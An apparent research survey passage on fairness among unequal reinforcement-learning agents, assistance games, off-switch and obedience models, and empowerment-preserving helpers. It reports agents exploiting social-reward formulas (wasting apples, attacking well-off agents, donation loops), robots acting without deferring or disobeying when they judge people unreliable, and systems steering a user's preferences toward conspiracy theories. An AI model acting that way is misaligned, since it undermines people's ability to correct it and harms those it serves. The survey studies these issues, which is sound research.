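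In Cleanup with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing, but it received the largest gifts. The equality score was 0.80, where 1 means equal rewards. Four agents trained on the group's total reward collected more, but their equality score was only 0.50. Kong and colleagues also put one agent of each kind among three selfish learners. The agent trained on the total reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing, whereas the LASE agent's gifts led one selfish learner to clean.

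Dividing by Q_best − Q_worst is good for weak partners because it compares a partner's help with what that partner could have done. A partner that can only help a little may therefore earn as large a share as one that can help a lot. But if nothing the partner does affects the giver, the giver has no reason to make a gift. The weak agent in the orchard is in roughly this position. LASE protects generous agents from selfish ones, but it shares reward in return for help, which some of the weakest agents can't give.

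### What goes wrong when agents are unequal

Hughes and colleagues warned that their method would need particular care in games with asymmetric outcomes. Demir and colleagues show why. They start from two standard games:

- In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Any coin is worth 1, but taking one of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. Cooperating means taking only one's own coins.
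- Their version of Harvest has ten agents, and the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

They then make the agents unequal in four ways.

| Game | What differs | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Rewards | A coin is worth 0.5 to the low-reward agent and 1.5 to the high-reward one. Losing a coin to the other costs the low-reward agent 1 and the high-reward agent 3. |
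| Coins | Effects of actions | When the "spawn-biased" agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for the next 25 steps. |
| Harvest | Rewards | An apple is worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. |
| Harvest | Effects of actions | Five agents have a beam with a wider reach. |

Inequity aversion failed badly in Harvest with unequal rewards because the penalty for being behind could exceed a low-reward agent's own reward. Suppose that all ten agents gather ten apples each, so that each low-reward agent gets 5 points and each high-reward agent gets 15. Five of a low-reward agent's nine companions are then 10 points ahead of it. Demir and colleagues set α to 3 in this game, so the agent's penalty is 3 × 5/9 × 10, or about 16.7. It ends up with about −11.7 points, even though it behaved as well as everyone else. In training, the low-reward agents stopped moving altogether,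 and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples.

Social value orientation led to violence instead. Both types of agent fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests low-reward agents were targeting them. The formula rewarded such attacks even if the targets had done nothing wrong. An agent that is out of the game collects nothing, so removing a high-reward agent brings the rewards closer together and moves the attacker's angle towards 45°.

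In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked poorly for the high-reward agent, and social value orientation was little better than ordinary training. In Harvest with unequal beams, inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent.

### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues argue that the formulas mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in conduct. Their first repair scales each agent's running sum e by that agent's own range, from the lowest value it has had so far to the highest:

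scaled e = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three. The longer sentence makes the betrayer look like the victim. After scaling, the betrayer scores 1, the best result in its range, and the partner scores 0. If both stay silent, each scores 0.67. In Harvest, scaling gives similar scores to agents that gather equally well, whatever an apple is worth to them.

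The second repair gives more influential agents a heavier duty by assigning each agent a multiplier for its social penalties. For inequity aversion in Harvest, the multiplier is 6 for high-reward and wide-beam agents and 4 for the others. The researchers set these numbers by hand and suggest that agents could learn them in future. Choosing them is hard because an unusual power is not always an advantage. In Coins, the spawn-biased agent has a lower multiplier than its ordinary partner, 8 against 13.5. When both behaved selfishly, its power put it at a disadvantage because its own coins filled the board and the partner collected most of them.

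With the third repair, an agent no longer needs to know everyone's rewards at all times. It learns how well others are doing when they come into view. For those out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see.

With all three repairs, both agents in Coins learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster. In Harvest with unequal rewards, low-reward agents went back to gathering, and the targeted attacks stopped. Returns rose and the apples lasted longer. With unequal beams, the two types ended up with similar returns and fought less. The experiments compare the original formulas with versions that have all three repairs, so they don't show how much each repair contributes.

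The agents in these games have the same learning ability, and all of them train with the same social formula. Between a person and an advanced AI system, designers could set only the AI's reward. For that case, the results suggest setting α, the weight on envy, to zero. A strong agent has little legitimate use for envy, and a dislike of being behind can lead agents to attack those with high rewards, as it did in these games.

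### A minimum standard of living

Judging agents by their own range can make poverty look fair. Suppose the weak agent in the orchard has never had more than one apple. Its range runs from 0 to 1, so split A gives it a perfect score. The strong agent, whose range runs from 0 to 9, also gets a perfect score, so the formula measures no inequality. Because the range covers only what an agent has experienced, a strong agent that has always kept a weak one poor faces a low standard for how it treats that agent.

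The scaled number was meant to measure whether agents are cooperating, not how well off they are, and it does that well. But a strong agent trained on it alone would have no reason to improve a weak agent's life beyond its usual level. The strong agent needs a second standard that does not depend on what the weak agent is used to.

Ethical embedding changes the rewards that the environment gives, so that agents with goals of their own still have reason to act ethically. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, test it in a game where five agents gather apples and each needs 15 to survive. Two gather efficiently, while the other three often lose the apple they are trying to pick up. Agents can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

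Each agent's reward is its ordinary reward plus an ethical reward times a weight. Ordinarily, an agent loses 1 per step until it has enough to survive, gains 1 for each apple it obtains and loses 1 for each it donates. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating after reaching the survival threshold, and −1 for taking from the box without justification. The method looks for the smallest weight that works:

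1. It trains the agents with a very large weight, 10 in this case, to see what ethical behaviour looks like.
2. It trains them again with a weight of 0, to see what selfish behaviour earns.
3. It works out, for each agent, the weight at which ethical behaviour pays as well as selfish behaviour, takes the largest of these and adds a little.
4. It retrains with that weight, and repeats the search if the agents still don't behave as they did in the first step.

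The resulting weight was 2.6. All five agents survived in every run with this weight, and in no run with a weight of 0. The two efficient agents together gave up about 44 points of ordinary reward, while the three inefficient ones together gained about 617. The efficient agents were still much better off, but the minimum of 15 apples was the same for every agent, however bad it was at gathering. The drawback is that someone has to decide what the minimum is and which actions count as ethical.

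Another option is to give more weight to whoever has less. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) trains all agents on one shared objective, which a single parameter, here called k, can shift from the total reward to the reward of the worst-off agent. In each update, an agent's interests count in proportion to 1/Vᵏ, where V is roughly the return it can expect. With k = 0, the objective is the total, and A, B and C tie in the orchard. With k = 1, the weak agent's interests count nine times as much as the strong one's at split A. Any k above 0 makes C the best split. The objective depends on actual returns, so a low return still counts as low even if the agent expected no better.

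### Satisfying the formula without helping anyone

An added reward term may let agents score well in ways its designers never intended. The attacks in Harvest are one example. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose found another in their version of Cleanup, described in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026). When they gave agents a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating apples, which left them all equal but with nothing.

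Under the inequity formula, a strong agent that is ahead and throws away one apple loses 1 in reward but reduces its penalty for being ahead by β, so it gains from waste if β is greater than 1. In the orchard, β therefore has to be above 0.5 for the agent to share and below 1 to keep it from preferring to destroy its surplus. With running sums, both limits shrink to roughly a ninth of these values, which leaves little room for error. A weighted sum with a positive λ does not encourage waste, since it never rewards an agent for anyone's loss.

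In the donation game, the designers closed a loophole in advance. With a weight of 2.6, donating an apple adds 0.7 × 2.6 − 1, or 0.82, to the agent's reward. If taking the apple back had no ethical penalty, the agent could gain another 1 by doing so and repeat the cycle forever, gaining 1.82 each time without feeding anyone. With the penalty for unjustified withdrawals, taking the apple back subtracts 1.6, so each cycle loses 0.78. This works because the designers thought of the trick, but a much more capable agent might find one they missed. The usual reply is to test the agent and then correct the formula, but this finds only the tricks that appear in testing.

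A basis for the weights other than trial and error would also help. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to get one from data on 40 people who chose between safe and risky options for themselves and a partner. They estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they had caused it themselves, and used that number as the weight of a guilt penalty. Their agents then chose the safe option 46 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48 percent. But the estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a weight of exactly 1, the agents chose the safe option 40 percent of the time, and they did only one training run with each weight. Basing the weight on human data is reasonable, but this result gives little support for it.

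### When others' rewards are hidden

All these formulas require a measure of how others are doing. In a simulation, the program can pass on everyone's reward, but people have no such number to share, and even the local version by Demir and colleagues relies on agents sharing their scores. Designers can instead reward the strong agent for how much others are able to do, as joint empowerment methods try to, or estimate others' rewards.

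Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. An agent that has found apples rewarding assumes that others do too. In Cleanup, the most productive group with access to true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest of its five agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected only about 12 percent fewer apples, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

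Part of this success came from looking ahead. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet, but it will soon have apples to eat. To allow for this, each agent also estimates how much reward it would expect from then on if it were in the other's position. This estimate made sense in these experiments because all agents had the same abilities. A much stronger agent would base the estimate on its own skills and probably overrate the weak agent's prospects. For example, it might see no harm in a fence that it could easily climb but the weak agent could not.

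Agents can differ in their tastes as well as their abilities. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others, the poorest agent still did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. But no method, with either kind of reward, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Mohamed and colleagues note that their approach can't handle agents that find entirely different things rewarding.

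Villin and Dimitrakakis infer what others want from how they behave. This is difficult because behaviour reflects both people's own wishes and their feelings about others. A cook who blocks the stove may need it, or may want to annoy a colleague. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, watching each agent in different groups is enough to separate the two. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly hostile cooks, they inferred each cook's wishes and then set how altruistic an AI partner was towards its colleague. They measured error as the gap between the colleague's results with this partner and with one that knew the colleague's true wishes, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The error was 0.025 after watching all three pairs of cooks and 0.33 after watching only one pair. With an earlier inference method, it was 0.45. Making the partner that used this method more altruistic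 did not help the colleague and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was pursuing things the colleague did not want.

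## Assistance games: helping a person whose goals must be inferred

An agent that cares about a weaker party can still do harm if it is wrong about what that party wants, as the overly altruistic AI partner sometimes was in the simulated kitchen. An assistance game is a cooperative game between a person and a machine in which only the person knows the goal, so the machine must infer it while helping. The machine has no separate interests to balance against the person's, so designers don't need to choose an altruism weight.

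### One reward, known to one player

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game has these parts:

- a set of states s, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current one and both players' actions
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and one for the machine, a_R
- a goal θ that chance picks at the start and only the person sees, although both know how likely each goal was
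- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- a discount factor γ for later rewards

Both players try to maximise the expected sum of the same discounted rewards, which gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals by finding the reward that would make their observed behaviour best. It assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

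Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, probably well above, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8, while a mixed batch would be worth 50. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes the mixed batch, which is worth 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

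Since θ is the only hidden information in the game, the machine can choose its best action from the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal. It doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities. Planning is still difficult because each action can affect what the machine learns next.

### When to ask

In a simple example, an assistant's user has one of two equally likely goals. Serving the right goal earns the assistant and the user +1 each, and serving the wrong one earns them −1 each. The assistant can also ask a question that reveals the goal but lowers the reward by 0.3, so asking always yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

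Now suppose the user gives a signal, perhaps by reaching for one of two tools, and the signal points to the right goal with probability p. Acting on it has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

| How often the signal is right | Value of acting on it | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Ask |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 | Act |

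An assistant that assumes its user is 90 percent reliable when the truth is 60 percent acts at once and earns 0.2, when a question would have earned 0.7. Overrating a weaker partner therefore harms that partner, even though the assistant aims only to help. An assistant that assumes 60 percent when the truth is 90 percent asks a needless question and loses only 0.1. In this example, overrating can lose as much as 0.7 and underrating no more than 0.3, so an assistant that is unsure how reliable its user is should lean towards asking.

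The example assumes that the user's answer removes the assistant's uncertainty, which is optimistic. If the answer is no more reliable than the signal, it can at best cancel the signal out, so the assistant loses 0.3 by asking and gains nothing. If the user is very confused, the assistant would need to ask several times or find better evidence.

The timing of help also matters. In a block-assembly task in *MindZero* (2026), a helper that takes too long to infer the goal is of limited use, and one that acts too early on a wrong guess can incur a large penalty.

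### When to accept correction

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without permission, which is worth the average of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
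- It can announce the action and wait. A rational person will stop it only if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0.

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. If U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, the expected value of acting is 0.4 and the expected value of waiting is 0.9. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting.

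This result depends on the person judging well. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.4e, which falls below 0.4 once e passes about 36 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. That seems right for a toddler, but a machine that greatly underrated an adult's judgement would reach the same conclusion about the adult, and more easily as the capability gap widens.

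The person's ignorance can have the same effect as their mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

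| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

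Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Knowing something the assistant doesn't, such as their own goals, protects the person. The assistant can safely leave every decision to the person if it can tell them everything it has observed, but that may be impractical for a system that observes far more than anyone could read. In some games, though, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange short messages makes the best assistant defer less. An assistant may even have a reason to limit what the person sees, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies.

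### AssistanceZero

Early experiments used small games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan for the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

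PPO, a standard RL algorithm, did badly. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The basic version contributed 0 percent of the house and the best variant 7.2 percent. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous because, unlike a shared reward, it gives the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building and do the work itself.

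AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining search with a neural network. The network reads the history of the game and produces four things: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type in each cell of the plan, and a probability for each action the person might take next. Training then repeats these steps:

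1. The program simulates an assistant action, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from its predictions and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation new to the search, estimates the future reward from there, and uses the result to update its view of the actions that led there.
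5. After many simulations, it picks an action, favouring those the search chose most often.
6. After a stretch of play, it adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true plan and what the simulated person actually did.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned to predict what a person would build next. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with the same simulated person on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

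| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage for chatbots, because it is hard to apply to this game.

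The researchers tried eight simulated people, and the choice greatly affected how good the resulting assistants were. In three minutes, real people completed 25 percent of a house. A simulated person trained purely to maximise reward completed about 80 percent, one that only imitated recorded play completed about 9 percent, and one that combined imitation with planning completed 26 percent. Training with the combined kind produced the best assistants, and training with the reward maximisers produced the worst. As in the asking example, an assistant that expects too much of its partner is less useful to a real person.

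Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1, and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when a person corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one wrong block, it would remove others like it.

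Sixteen people is a small sample, but the differences in ratings are large. The setting was also unusually favourable, because each person had an exact plan on screen, the plan never changed and nobody else had a stake in the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training language models in a similar way, using written task descriptions as the hidden goals and a second model to judge whether the assistant has completed each task.

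### A guarantee, and what it asks of the person

AssistanceZero works well in practice but has no proof of how close it comes to the best possible help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current goal and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward.

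The researchers measure assistance regret, which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. With their algorithms and α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree in advance on a code for signalling changes of plan, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 63 percent in every such game, unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is false.

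The proof assumes that both sides run suitable algorithms. The person has to compute a plan for both players and follow it long enough for the assistant to learn, while the assistant only has to learn from the rewards it sees. It is strange to give the person the harder job if they are the weaker party. The guarantee shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it does not cover someone who acts as people usually do.

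### Reading actions as messages

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

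Suppose the robot starts out 80 percent sure that the person wants the tall shape, but the person wants the wide one and puts their block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone building the wide shape would then always put the next block at the side, and someone building the tall shape would do so half the time. The robot therefore raises its probability for the wide shape from 20 percent to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33 percent, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting the person's block on top would not have helped either, so no move gets the person what they want.

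Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that the person chose their action partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top, with no extra effort, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. The researchers call the robot's reasoning pragmatic and the person's pedagogic. They prove that one round of this reasoning, which is fast to compute, gives the best possible result if every goal has its own distinct signal and signalling takes the person no extra effort.

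The proof treats the person as almost perfectly rational, and the researchers tested the method on the block example without human participants. The pragmatic robot does worse than the literal one when people are not trying to signal their goal. With the same starting probabilities, someone who wants the tall shape and just builds will put a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will misread them. Among people who don't signal, it completes the right shape in 60 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the literal robot. With people who do signal, the pragmatic robot always succeeds, and the literal one still succeeds 80 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot therefore does better in this example only if more than half of people signal.

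Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions. They reply that such a robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. This is an advantage for anyone who works out how to use it, but a weaker party may not work this out.

### Wrong models of human error

All these methods need a model of how people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round, infers the person's preferences from the orders so far, and may disobey. With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that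 always obeys.

One remedy Milli and colleagues offer is to make the robot's model too rich rather than too simple. A robot that considers irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to at first, but still learns what the person wants. Another is to estimate preferences by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. The robot then takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, so it avoids the mistake in the asking example.

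A third remedy is to have the robot check whether its model is bad. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always follow the first order it receives. The researchers therefore had the robot obey ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

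These remedies assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which isn't always true. A person may misjudge a pension contract more badly than a lunch order. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible for competent adults but gives little protection to someone whose own orders would harm them.

### Goals that the assistant can change

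The standard game fixes θ at the start, but an assistant may influence what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the mathematics to let θ change in response to the assistant's actions. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them at first, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100 to him.

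A system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system does nothing in many situations. Training on users' feedback can also reward manipulation.

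Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will determine which influence is acceptable, since the same numbers could describe either an unwelcome change in someone's preferences or one that most people would welcome. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. But friends have roughly equal influence over each other. An assistant with much greater foresight could steer someone's preferences without their noticing, and the person's later approval would then be weak evidence that the assistant had helped.

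Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* that constant assistance can leave people dependent and erode their skills. They argue that coaching does not fit an assistance game, because the learner wants to perform well now, while the coach should help the learner perform well alone later. Their coach is designed to raise the reward the learner could expect if all help stopped. In a study of 33 people using a drone-racing simulator, 40 minutes with this coach cut lap times by 27.9 percent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent for two earlier methods. The learner's and coach's rewards could agree if θ included the learner's wish to become skilled, but an assistant that infers goals from behaviour could easily miss that wish, because someone struggling through a lap mostly shows a wish to finish it.

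### Several people, and everyone else

An assistant's only user has no reason to mislead it, since that would only make its help worse. But when an assistant acts for more than one person, each of these people, called its principals, may gain by exaggerating what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that watches several people act, infers what each wants and then maximises the sum of their rewards. The paper applies Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting. If people care mainly about what the assistant will do, a deterministic rule for choosing the assistant's actions can make honesty everyone's best policy only by limiting the possible outcomes to two or by letting one person choose. In the paper's simulation, one person could pull the assistant towards their own goal by acting as if they wanted something more than they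 did.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* proposes that the assistant learn from actions whose results matter to the people taking them. Someone who pretends to prefer paperclips then has to live with the paperclips they have made. A follow-up with the same title by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proves that everyone does best by acting honestly if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions. Caring less than that can still reduce manipulation. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when people care as much about their own action as about the assistant's.

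This protection probably weakens as the capability gap widens. In the office-supplies example, the person makes two items and the robot then makes 90 or 100, so the person's own output hardly matters by comparison. The person therefore loses very little by pretending and could gain a lot.

Someone also has to decide how to combine people's rewards, because an assistant that maximises their sum has no reason to share the orchard's apples evenly.

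An assistant that serves one person takes others into account only as far as that person cares about them. If the strong agent in the orchard wants only apples, its ideal assistant will help it take nine and leave the weak agent with one, because the weak agent's hunger does not affect the reward that the assistant and the strong agent share. Even an assistant that infers its user's goal perfectly can therefore harm bystanders, for instance by reducing what they are able to do. Designers could count everyone affected as a principal, but the assistant would then have to learn what each of them wants, and it can learn little about someone who never gets a chance to act in front of it.

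## Protecting what the weaker party is able to do

An assistant may be able to see what a bystander can do even when it knows little about what the bystander wants. For example, it can tell that a locked door limits where the bystander can go without knowing where they want to go. Several research groups have therefore trained agents to preserve or widen others' options without inferring their goals. They usually measure those options with a quantity called empowerment.

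### Measuring empowerment in bits

Let A be an agent's action and S′ its state some steps later. Empowerment is the mutual information between them:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss counts as 1 bit. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before they see the action, and H(S′ | A) is their uncertainty after they see it. The difference measures how much the action determines the later state.

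Suppose a weak agent on a grid picks one of four moves with equal probability, and each move always has the same result. H(S′ | A) is then 0, so the agent's empowerment equals H(S′).

- If the moves lead to four different cells, each cell has probability 1/4 and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If boxes block two of the moves, the agent stays put half the time and reaches each of two other cells a quarter of the time. Empowerment is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.
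- If a strong agent freezes it, only one result is possible and empowerment is 0 bits.

Now suppose the strong agent ignores the weak agent's move and carries the weak agent to one of the four cells at random. The weak agent still visits all four equally often, so H(S′) is 2 bits. But its move has no effect on where it ends up, so H(S′ | A) is also 2 bits and empowerment is 0. Counting the cells it can reach would not show this loss, because the count is still four.

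The original definition, from 2005, takes the highest value over all ways of choosing actions. With two moves blocked, that maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because the agent could make the three results equally likely. Many recent methods use effective empowerment, which is based on how the agent actually behaves. This is easier to estimate, but an agent that always takes the same route scores 0 however many routes are open to it.

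The formula doesn't include a reward, so the strong agent doesn't need to know what the weaker party wants, but it does need to know what actions the weaker party can take and where they lead.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure of options that ignores a person's goals also misses much of what they care about. It gives a warm room and a freezing one of the same size the same score, and it counts losing the one exit a person needs no more than losing one they would never use. People also willingly give up some options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family with a new child, which has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

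The score can also depend on how designers describe the actions, an objection that *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) raises against empowerment. For example, if the weak agent picks at random among four buttons with different effects, adding a second button for "north" lowers its score from 2 bits to 1.92, although the agent can still do everything it could before.

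Having more options doesn't help someone who can't handle them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that accounts for this. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates C, roughly the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is log₂ ΣC², summed over these goals. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has 1 bit. Someone with four goals and a 50 percent chance of achieving whichever one they pursue has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. An AI system using this measure would limit the number of options it offers and would sometimes ask for confirmation in case the person had made a mistake. The work is purely theoretical so far, and the measure requires a good model of how people behave.

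### Helpers that widen a person's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In one simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that chose the person's goal from a list of two always succeeded when the list included the true goal, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the list left out the true goal, the assistant succeeded 55 percent of the time. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

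Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. The copilot's reward included a term for how widely the craft's position would vary after random moves, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the term. When the researchers gave the term too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented landing.

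In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper for the variety of states another agent could reach. The helper learned to stand on a switch that kept a door open for the other agent. When the other agent's apple lay in a dead end, some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have few options inside. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way. Achieving a goal often closes off other options, so a helper that only preserves options can get in the way.

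*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* brought the approach to larger environments by training a neural network to estimate effective empowerment. It also proved that greater empowerment raises a lower bound on a person's average reward if the helper looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states. Because the bound applies to the average over all those goals, someone with a particular goal may still be worse off. None of the experiments involved real people. In a simulated cramped kitchen, an artificial cook scored 91 with this helper, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward.

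*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. It uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points where the programmer has an important decision to make, and trains the assistant to help the programmer reach those points.

### Penalties for side effects

A strong agent with a task of its own may only need to avoid closing off options. Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for changing what it could achieve in future. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the return the agent could get on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes:

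r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

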